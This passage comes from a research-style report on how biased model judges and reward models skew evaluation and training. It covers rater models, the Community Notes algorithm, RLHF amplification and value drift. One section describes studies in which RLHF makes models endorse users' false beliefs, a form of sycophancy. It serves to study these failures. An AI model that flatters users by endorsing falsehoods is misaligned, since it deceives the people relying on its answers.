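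Absorption is most serious when every question favours the same side, as may be true of the Defining Issues Test. One remedy is to compare systems that score equally on a different test without contested content, such as writing computer-checked proofs. This assumes that systems equally good at proofs are equally good at arguing about ethics, which is doubtful.

### Models of raters

When several raters mark the same answers, a statistical model can estimate how each of them marks. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied a standard one, the many-facet Rasch model, to human and model ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5:

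log odds of the next score up = quality − rater's severity − criterion's severity − threshold

"Next score up" means, for example, a 4 instead of a 3. Quality refers to the summary, and a strict rater has a high severity. A criterion has a high severity when good marks on it are hard to get, and the threshold is how hard it is to move from the lower score to the next one up. If the right-hand side is zero, the two scores are equally likely. If a rater who is one unit stricter marks the same summary, the chance of the higher score falls from 50% to 27%.

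On Sunkavalli's 977 Brazilian practice essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Their scores correlated almost equally well with human marks (between .47 and .56), because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low a judge's marks are overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluator should measure the conclusion effect again whenever the judge changes.

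Severity alone doesn't favour a side, since a strict rater takes points off everyone. To measure bias, the model needs another term:

\+ rater's bias × side

Side is +½ for answers that support a proposal and −½ for answers that oppose it, so the rater's bias is the gap between the two at equal quality. Many models leave out this bias term. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that they usually assume a rater is equally severe with everyone, which may be unrealistic when the rater is biased towards some of the people being rated.

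Dubois and colleagues' framework includes a similar term to detect judges that favour a particular model's answers, and an evaluator could adapt it to detect judges that favour a particular conclusion. The framework can also group raters, so that the estimate for a rater with few marks draws on data from similar raters. In one of their examples, a person and a model judge seemed to disagree more than chance would predict. Agreement rose considerably after the researchers removed each one's average severity from the predicted scores, so most of the disagreement arose because one marked more harshly than the other. Evaluators could use the same step to see how systems would rank without the judges' biases.

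*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, appears to present a later version of this framework. It emphasises that evaluators can run such simulations without paying for new judgments. The examples in both papers use simulated data, so they show how the calculations work but not how biased real judges are.

Adding terms to a model until it fits can solve a problem or hide one. *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes the stricter view, held by Rasch's followers, that a poor fit is information about the questions, the raters or the quality being measured. If no single quality score can explain how left-wing and right-wing raters mark an essay, they may mean different things by "good reasoning", in which case a correction would only average their definitions.

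A more basic limitation is that the model estimates quality from the same marks that contain the bias. Suppose three raters favour the proposal by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 units. The model would fit the marks equally well if it overestimated the quality of every answer supporting the proposal by 1.0 unit and estimated the raters' biases as 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Without further information, it can estimate the differences between the raters' biases but not the bias they share. Matched arguments supply that information, because the analyst can require the model to assign the same quality to both sides of a pair.

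Methods that move judges towards their average have the same weakness. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to bring ten model judges' rankings closer to their consensus. On a set of 100 new questions, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This is a good result for biases that differ between judges, such as each judge's preference for its own answers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges share a bias, the method may reinforce it.

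### The Community Notes method

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, corrects for raters' views without asking what they are. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict each rating as

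rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The rater term measures how generous a rater is. Each viewpoint is a number that the program learns from the ratings alone, so people who like the same notes get similar numbers. In practice, the numbers roughly match left and right in politics. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they aren't. Only the note term counts towards publication, and it is high when people on both sides like the note.

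Suppose 90 of 100 raters are on the left. All 90 find note P helpful, and the other ten don't. Note Q is found helpful by 81 of the 90 and nine of the ten. Both notes have 90 helpful ratings, so their simple averages are the same. With an overall mean of 0.5, rater terms of zero, and viewpoints of +1 and −1 for the two groups, the note term is 0 for P and 0.4 for Q. In the original system, X displayed notes whose note term reached 0.40.

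These figures leave out one step. When it fits the equation, the program minimises

Σ (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (mean² + rater terms² + note terms²) + 0.03 × (viewpoints²)

The larger penalty on the mean, rater and note terms makes the program explain ratings by viewpoint where it can, so a note gets a high note term only if people with different views rate it helpful. In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats rated the notes chosen this way about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points more.

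An evaluator could score essays in the same way by replacing notes with answers. But it would be risky to copy the step in which Wojcik and colleagues dropped raters who agreed with a note's provisional result less than 66% of the time, and then fitted the equation again. This removes careless or malicious raters, but it could also remove careful raters with unusual views. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) write in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the remaining raters have equal influence once the program has allowed for their ideology, and therefore propose adding a term for each rater's quality.

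### AI-written notes on X

A field study shows that the note term depends on more than how much people like a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker had language models write 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

Raters liked the AI notes more than the human notes, by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Yet the average note term was almost the same for AI notes (0.25) as for human notes (0.24), and X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes.

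Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. AI writers could only respond to posts that enough users had already flagged, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The penalty is the same size however many ratings a note has, so it pulls the note term closer to zero when a note has few. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant advantage. With essays, the same raters would likewise need to mark every system's answers.

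The score also doesn't measure accuracy directly. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary more often than human notes, sometimes because the note corrected a joke. AI notes also cited mainstream news outlets more often (Reuters appeared in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human notes), so raters' trust in such outlets may have affected their ratings.

Trust may be a separate line of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the equation to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second viewpoint for each rater improved predictions, while adding a third helped little. They interpret the second viewpoint as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X displayed 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second viewpoint, compared with 11.7% of those that divided them most.

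This does not prove that X wrongly hid good notes. Notes that split people on the second viewpoint had low note terms even when Andreou and Sirivianos included both viewpoints, and some may have been less helpful. But an evaluator who balances raters only by party should not assume the panel is balanced in other ways. On assisted dying, for example, religious and secular raters may disagree more than left and right do.

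Opposing sides can also approve of a wrong answer. For much of the twentieth century, doctors of every political persuasion thought that stress and stomach acid caused most ulcers. A note saying so would have had a high note term, and a note correctly blaming bacteria would have had a low one. The method is useful for finding answers whose appeal doesn't depend on a known disagreement, but it also gives high scores to mistakes that both sides share.

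### When one side has better arguments

Evaluators should remove only the part of the score difference that is due to the conclusion itself. Suppose answers supporting a proposal average 6.5 and answers opposing it average 5.0, while matched arguments score 0.5 points higher when they support the proposal. The evaluator should remove 0.5 points of the difference and leave the other 1.0. Equalising the averages would also remove the points that supporting answers earned through better reasoning. For the same reason, a test of problem-solving should still give credit for reaching settled conclusions.

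If the people who matched the arguments share a blind spot, even a correction based on matched arguments will move the judge's scores towards their view. Sunkavalli tried to correct judges' severity using 100 human-marked essays. Subtracting each judge's average difference from the human marks reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge had wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After correction, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%. The human marks came from practice-essay websites and contained errors, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

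Evaluators can rely less on taste by scoring essays on flaws that people on both sides of an issue can verify, such as an invalid step, a false quotation or a statistic that doesn't support the claim. A judge that takes off two points for an invalid step in one side's essay should do the same for the other side. This gives evaluators a firm standard for part of what makes reasoning good, but they have no similar check on how much weight an argument from dignity or liberty deserves.

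### Simpler steps

Some evaluators can avoid most of this statistical work. Telling the judge to ignore the conclusion is easiest, but it did not reliably work for Zahraei and colleagues. Hiding the conclusion is better where the reasons don't reveal it. To check whether they do, an evaluator can ask a second model to guess the conclusion from the edited text. If it guesses correctly much more than half the time, the judge can probably guess too.

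Mixing judges helps when their biases point in different directions. Averaging a judge with an effect of +1.4 and one with −1.0 leaves +0.2, but averaging three judges with +1.0 leaves +1.0. The judges should mark separately. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that when model judges debated, several biases, such as favouring longer answers, increased sharply after the first exchange. A design in which another model reviews the judges' verdicts resisted these biases better. The paper did not test for a conclusion effect, but a judge could easily become more confident in a shared conclusion after reading other judges' defences of it.

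Reporting scores by side needs only a label for each answer's conclusion. For A and B, it gives this table.

| System | Answers that agree with the judge | Answers that disagree | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.10 (80 answers) | 3.70 (20 answers) | 4.82 |
| B | 5.54 (30 answers) | 4.22 (70 answers) | 4.62 |

B scores higher on both sides but lower overall because most of A's answers are on the side the judge favours. Weighting the two sides equally gives A 4.40 and B 4.88. This removes the effect from the comparison without estimating its size, and it handles the interaction without sorting strong answers from weak ones. The weakness is that some cells contain few answers. A's score for disagreeing answers is based on only 20, and these may concern easier or harder questions than the rest.

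The evaluator can prevent this before the test by asking every system to argue both sides of every question. All systems then agree with the judge equally often, so a bonus for agreement can't put one ahead of another. If a system refuses to argue one side, the evaluator should report the refusal separately instead of counting it as a bad argument. Assigned sides don't show which conclusions a system reaches on its own, so finding that out requires a separate test.

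## Training a model on a score that favours a conclusion

Correcting a biased score after a test helps people who compare finished systems, but not a developer who has already used the score as a reward in training. Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour, so a bias too slight to change a ranking can still determine which conclusion the trained model gives.

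### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model that a developer has altered to output a single number instead of the next word. The developer trains it on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the answer that a person or a model judge preferred. Most developers use a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

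Training adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts the labels as well as it can. If A and B win equally often, they get the same reward. If A wins 55% of the time, its reward is higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

The labels don't record why A won. A's advantage is 0.2 whether slightly more raters found it clearer or whether the two answers were equally clear and slightly more raters shared A's conclusion.

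Comparisons also don't record by how much A won, so they can enlarge a bias before anyone trains a model on the rewards. The judge in the earlier pairwise scoring example added only 0.3 points out of 10 to essays it agreed with, yet picked them about 98% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices learns a reward gap of almost 4, about 20 times the gap for a 55% preference.

### From a reward to a trained model

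The developer then trains a second model, called the policy, to write answers that earn high rewards. If reward were the only aim, the policy might drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting policy

The divergence (in full, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence) measures how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved. A large β holds the policy near its start. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

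new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Suppose two equally good answers start at 50% each, and one gets a bonus of 0.2 for its conclusion. Let *p* be the new probability of the favoured answer. As *p* rises, the expected reward grows at a rate of 0.2 and the penalty grows at a rate of β × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The two rates are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and *p* is about 88%. With β = 0.05, they are 54.6 to 1 and *p* is about 98%.

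The table repeats the calculation for other preferences, always starting from 50%.

| How often the judge prefers the favoured answer | Reward gap | Result with β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |

With β = 1, the policy reproduces the judge's preference, and with a smaller β it exaggerates that preference. It does so for the same reason that someone betting on a coin that lands heads 55% of the time should bet on heads every time.

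Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of a group of answers to the same question. The training that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used does this too. The usual version of GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are equally good and there is no random error in the scores, a bonus of 0.02 for the favoured conclusion pushes the model towards it as strongly as a bonus of 2.

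### What limits the effect

A difference in quality can outweigh the bonus. With a bonus of 0.2 and β = 0.1, if the other answer is better by 0.3, the favoured answer ends up 0.1 behind and its probability falls from 50% to 27%. The result also depends on the starting policy. With the same bonus and β, an answer that starts at 1% rises only to about 7%. The bias also has to favour the same side on related questions, or its effects will partly cancel.

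The formula describes an optimum. Real training stops before reaching it, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. A reward model also makes errors, which the policy may learn to exploit, so the result can be weaker or stranger than the formula predicts.

The average reward for each conclusion doesn't always predict the direction of the change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied how often a model endorses a user's false belief after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure just described. They prove that endorsement becomes more common when the endorsing answers have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than the correcting ones. When β is large, this is approximately a comparison of average rewards. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether endorsement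 becomes more common.

Counting wins can therefore mislead. Suppose raters prefer an endorsing answer to nine out of ten corrections by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth correction by 99 to 1. The endorsing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its reward is 0.09 below the average correction's, so weak optimisation makes endorsement less common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour endorsement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more answers, the chosen answer endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts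 where endorsement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. This supports the theory's main prediction, although choosing among finished answers is a milder test than training.

Raters who share the user's mistake would produce the same labels as raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they did not test this.

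### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that training a reward model on plain facts would keep politics out of it. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that are small by current standards, on four sets of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tempt models into falsehoods, and very obvious facts written by other language models.

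GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics, which were used to measure political lean. One pair sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against the claim that abortion should be illegal. The left-wing statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

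The lean varied by topic. Adding each topic's regression coefficient to the main one shows that the fact-trained models scored left-wing statements about 0.23 higher on labour unions, but right-wing statements 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.23 means preferring the left-wing statement 56% of the time. That preference is weak, but if two full answers differed by the same amount, a model that gave them equally often would give the higher-scoring one 91% of the time after training with β = 0.1.

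Fulay and colleagues tested whether political content in the training data or the style of the statements could explain the lean. Political content was rare (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others), and the lean remained after they removed what they found. They also trained a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words, in case false statements and right-wing ones shared a stylistic feature, such as more negations. Its lean resembled the larger models' only on the dataset of facts written by language models, so style may explain the result for that dataset but probably not for the other three.

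Other explanations are possible. Models may learn to associate certain facts with certain politics before this training, as with climate change. Some of the political statements also contain factual claims, such as that clean energy will create jobs, and a reward model trained on truth should respond to those. The test pairs may also be uneven. A small model that classified them rated the left-wing statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-wing ones only 65% likely to be conservative.

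Training the same models with the true and false labels swapped would help to show where the left-wing lean comes from. If the lean reversed, the models must link left-wing statements with truth in some way. If it stayed, it probably came from the underlying model.

### Values that a reward model inherits

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) take up the question that Fulay and colleagues left open. They argue that a reward model gets some of its values from the language model it is built on, whatever labels it later learns from.

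They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. This ranks all possible one-token answers, so they don't have to guess which ones to try. They then use a word list that psychologists had validated to find where words for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends") fall in the ranking.

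The test covered ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference between the two families was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Both ranked communion words highly, with an average of 5 in the top 10 tokens for Gemma and 3.7 for Llama, but only Llama's top 10 included any agency words.

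The same difference appears in the original language models, before any reward training. Christian and colleagues showed this by inverting the optimisation formula. If training on a reward turns one policy into another, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the reward, up to a constant and a scale. They treated Llama as if it were Gemma after such training and calculated which tokens the implied reward would favour. After a correction for very rare tokens, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

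They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. That amount was not enough to do the same for reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family that favours communion more strongly than Gemma does.

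An evaluator could therefore recruit a balanced panel of raters and still get a reward model with a bias that none of the raters introduced. It is less clear how much this matters for reasoning scores. A preference for "freedom" over "love" as a one-word answer may have little influence on how a reward model scores a long argument about drug policy, and Christian and colleagues did not test the effect by training policies on these rewards. Token rankings are an easy first check, but matched arguments would still be the better test for a reward model, as they are for a judge.

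### Value changes that nobody aimed for

Post-training can also change a model's values when the developer is trying to teach it something else. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions, on topics such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Most of the change came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and its neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, its neutrality hardly changed and it became 15 points more supportive of immigration. Both datasets are popular for teaching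 models to follow instructions, and neither focuses on immigration.

Training on preferences usually did much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that in standard datasets the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance. In the formula, a reward gap of zero leaves the probabilities where they started, however small β is. When the researchers made pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training did change the models' stances. The summary that ordinary preference data causes minimal change may be a little too strong, since support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. (The conclusion gap in Tulu-3's judgments also grew at this stage.)

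*Helpfulness Hurts* reports a more alarming result about values that a developer has deliberately trained into a model. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model trained on 3,000 documents about compassion towards animals. They then trained one copy to be a helpful assistant and another to write code, using 5,000 examples for each. On English questions from ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals, the model scored 60.2% before this further training. Afterwards, the coding copy scored 65.2% and the helpful copy 35.7%.

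One question came from a farmer considering culling wild horses. The helpful copy discussed permits and costs and scored 0%. The coding copy also described culling as effective but mentioned the ethical concerns and humane alternatives, and scored 100%.

The helpful copy may simply have become a worse model. It scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the original, and its training data had known quality problems. Seawell and colleagues address this with a second experiment that used GRPO and different helpfulness data. The helpful model again scored lower, at 15.4% compared with 30.3% for the coding model. But the two GRPO runs used different reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Both models also scored well below the original, so training on coding did not protect compassion in this case.

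Results on a second benchmark, which tests moral reasoning under uncertainty, add to the doubt about the size of the effect. The coding copy led the helpful copy by 25.5 points in a run of 67 English questions, but by 2.8 points on the 67 English questions in a multilingual run. The overall gap disappeared in the multilingual run, which the researchers attribute mainly to the Hindi questions, but those questions can't explain why the English lead shrank too. A single model judge marked everything, and nobody has repeated the work on a larger model or with a third kind of training data.

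### When training on one side removes an ability

Rewarding one side's conclusions can also make a model worse at reasoning about the other side. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options. As expected, the models increasingly chose the favoured side by default, even on topics left out of the training.

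The models also lost the ability to take the other side when told to. To find out whether they were refusing or no longer knew how, Dierking and colleagues asked them to say which option expressed a given view, without having to endorse it. Most failures happened because the models could not recognise which option expressed the view. After they stopped choosing the other side's option, the models could still argue for that side in their own words for a while, but this ability also declined with more training.

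If developers train a model on scores from a judge that mistakes disagreement for weak reasoning, the model may therefore become worse at arguing for the side the judge marked down. A later test of both sides would then measure a real difference in ability. Some of this loss is easy to repair. In one model, a small amount of further training on recognition questions raised both recognition and compliance from near zero to more than 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default.

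Dierking and colleagues also propose a change to the objective. The developer sets a target mix of perspectives for contested questions and penalises the policy for departing from it. In the best solution, each perspective's share is proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training gives one side 98%, the target is 50% and α is 0.5, that side's share falls to about 87%. The best answers within each perspective stay the best, so the policy can still learn to argue well. The researchers have tried a practical version in only two settings, and someone has to choose the target.

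Fairer data later in training may not undo a lean the model learned earlier. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They mixed the two parties' answers in eleven proportions and trained models on each mixture. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers closer to the proportions in the data.

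The researchers then tried to remove the lean from one model. A second round of imitation on a roughly balanced mixture worked, however strong the lean was. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, left the lean almost intact when the pairs were balanced. This follows from the formula, since balanced labels imply a reward gap of zero. To remove an extreme lean, a clear majority of pairs had to favour the other party. For some starting points, several methods, including GRPO, could not restore balance with any mixture, probably because the model almost never produced the other party's answer, so there was nothing to reward. Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models could pick up the lean by learning from the biased model's answers to ordinary tasks, even when those tasks included no opinion questions.

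### Rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how a developer can use a rubric's score as the reward for tasks without checkable answers, such as advice on a moral dilemma. Training on checkable answers is a special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches the known one. A rubric can also help with reasoning quality when answers are checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a right-or-wrong reward would not penalise.

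A slanted rubric is a more serious problem when it is used as a training reward. In an average MoReBench rubric, a criterion that names the right decision is worth about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a modest advantage in a test score, but using it as a reward with β = 0.05 would raise the model's chance of choosing the favoured decision from 50% to about 76% when the answers are otherwise equal.

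The model judge's bias also affects how it scores each criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with several judges, warns that the trained models inherit the judges' biases, and that combining judges removes only the biases the judges don't share. Its method also drops the answers on which the judges disagree most. On contested questions, those could include answers that would have revealed a judge's bias.

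A rubric lets the developer see what training will reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. They had a model rank answers using the constitution, then calculated the weights on the criteria that best predicted its rankings. When Gemma did the ranking, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to spot in an ordinary reward model. With the rubric, the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty, and the models they trained became much less sensitive to what users said they liked.

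### From a judge's bias to a model's goals

In the same paper, Gaebler and colleagues come closest to tracing a bias from the labels to the trained model. They had a model recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards gender stereotypes and trained reward models on the results. They then used each reward model to pick the best answers from a fixed set, and trained policies to imitate those answers.

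Policies trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often when the labels were more biased. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Rubric-based rewards passed on very little of it. The rubric could measure whether a model treated men and women differently but not which of them benefited, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype. Designers of a reasoning reward could do something similar by including a criterion for holding both sides to the same standard but none for which side an answer takes. Other criteria might still act as proxies for a side, as a criterion for numerical evidence could on assisted dying.

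In a second experiment, the researchers raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones by the same amount. The trained models' answers moved to the right, even on political topics excluded from training. Different reward weights produced a range of political positions about as wide as that among existing commercial and open models. A scorer that gives more credit to one side's arguments can therefore shift a model's politics beyond the questions it scored.

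A judge may pass on its preferences to another model even when the answers it judges are unrelated to them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a biased judge could influence another model through its choices between texts unrelated to the bias. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar but small effect from a judge's scores in some of the settings they tried.

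These experiments show that a biased scorer can change a model's answers, but the researchers supplied the bias in all of them. Gaebler and colleagues flipped labels and set political weights by hand. Zahraei and colleagues measured the biases that judges already have, but did not train models on the resulting scores. Nobody seems to have trained a policy on a judge's natural bias towards conclusions and measured how much the policy changes. Gaebler and colleagues also trained their policies on a fixed set of answers, whereas developers often let a policy write new answers throughout training, which gives it more chances to exploit the reward. On the other hand, a company combines many rewards and datasets, some of which may dilute or oppose a particular judge's bias.

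There is even less evidence that training a model to give different answers also changes its goals. A model that has learned to write essays in favour of assisted dying may have acquired a preference about assisted dying, or only a habit of writing what scored well. Researchers can't easily distinguish the two with questionnaires or essays, because these resemble the training.

To test whether a model takes on a judge's preferences, researchers could start with a judge for which matched arguments have shown how much the conclusion alone changes the score. They would train one copy of a model on the judge's raw scores and another on scores corrected for this effect, using the same questions and number of steps. They would then compare the copies' essays on contested topics left out of the training. They would also give both copies practical tasks that involve the same values but don't ask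 for an opinion, such as drawing up a shortlist of charities for a donor. If only the essays differed, the copy trained on raw scores had probably learned to write for the judge. If the shortlists differed too, that would be much better evidence that it had taken on the judge's preferences.

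## Reading a correlation between capability and values

Training can pass a judge's preferences to a model, so the models that score highest may also share the judge's opinions. Suppose the ten models with the best scores on a set of reasoning tests support legal assisted dying more often than the ten with the worst. Better reasoning may lead to that view, but at least three other explanations fit the same pattern.

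### Four explanations

Capability scores may correlate with a value because the test rewards that value. If a judge adds points for agreement, scores and values will correlate even when ability and values are unrelated. Suppose true reasoning quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across models, and the share of answers that agree with the judge has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If each agreeing answer gets a 1-point bonus, score and agreement will correlate at 0.37. With a 2-point bonus, the correlation is 0.62.

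Capable models may share a value because they had similar training. A handful of companies build most of the strongest models, using overlapping collections of text and similar post-training methods. A biased reward can have the same result. If several developers train on scores that favour one side, their models' values actually change, so the correlation will persist on an unbiased test.

Ability may help a model express or apply a value. A weak model that misreads half the questions will seem to have no settled opinion, while a strong model with the same leaning will show it consistently.

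Or better reasoning may lead to the value, much as careful checking leads a mathematician to give up a false theorem.

| Explanation | If ability is measured only on checkable tasks | If one model is given more time to reason | If equally able models have different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test rewards the value | Correlation disappears | No shift in values | Values differ |
| Capable models share training | Correlation remains | No shift in values | Values differ |
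| Ability helps apply a value | Correlation remains | Clearer answers, in the direction the model already leaned | Values differ, but each model applies its own well |
| Better reasoning leads to the value | Correlation remains | Shift towards the value | Values are similar |

The easiest check is to measure ability only with proofs, program tests and other checkable answers. If the correlation disappears, the original test was probably rewarding the value, although the correlation could also weaken because skill at proofs may be a poor guide to skill at ethics. If the correlation remains, researchers can compare a model with its reasoning switched on and off, which keeps its weights the same. But the developer trained the model to reason, and that training may also have changed the model's values. The best comparison is between equally able models that were deliberately trained differently,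 but it is expensive and rare.

### Whether reasoning makes models more utilitarian

The best-studied example concerns utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total outcome. Some psychologists think people make more utilitarian judgments when they deliberate coolly. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked whether the same is true of language models. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path.

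Pfeffer and colleagues sent each model the same short prompt 1,000 times per dilemma. It asked whether to pull the lever or push the person, and requested a yes or no. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On the footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time and refused to answer another 33.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues call this clear evidence of a systematic shift, though they acknowledge that they tried only one wording. A thousand requests give a precise figure for each model, but the comparison is between only two models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning.

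In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with four OpenAI models and then varied the prompt. One version swapped the order of "yes" and "no", which made little difference on the trolley problem. Another described the scenario instead of naming it, and a third asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table shows the percentage of 100 requests in which each model gave the utilitarian answer.

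| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Trolley, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

The trolley result did not hold up when the prompt was reworded. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, but with either new wording it endorsed pulling the lever almost every time. Himmelreich argues that the advisory question "Should I...?" triggered the model's safety training. That is probably only part of the cause, because one of the new wordings, the described version, seems to have kept the advisory question, and GPT-4o still said yes every time. Either way, a refusal is weak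 evidence of a moral objection to pulling the lever.

The case against a utilitarian shift on the trolley problem depends mainly on GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason before answering and still said yes every time, but it also said yes when the meanings of yes and no were reversed, so its answers show very little about its views.

The footbridge result partly held up. When the prompt described the scene, the reasoning models often answered yes and the other two never did. But o3's rate of yes answers fell from 43% to 9% when the question became whether pushing was permissible. A general commitment to utilitarianism should not depend so heavily on wording. GPT-4o's rate on the original trolley prompt also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same model version and prompt.

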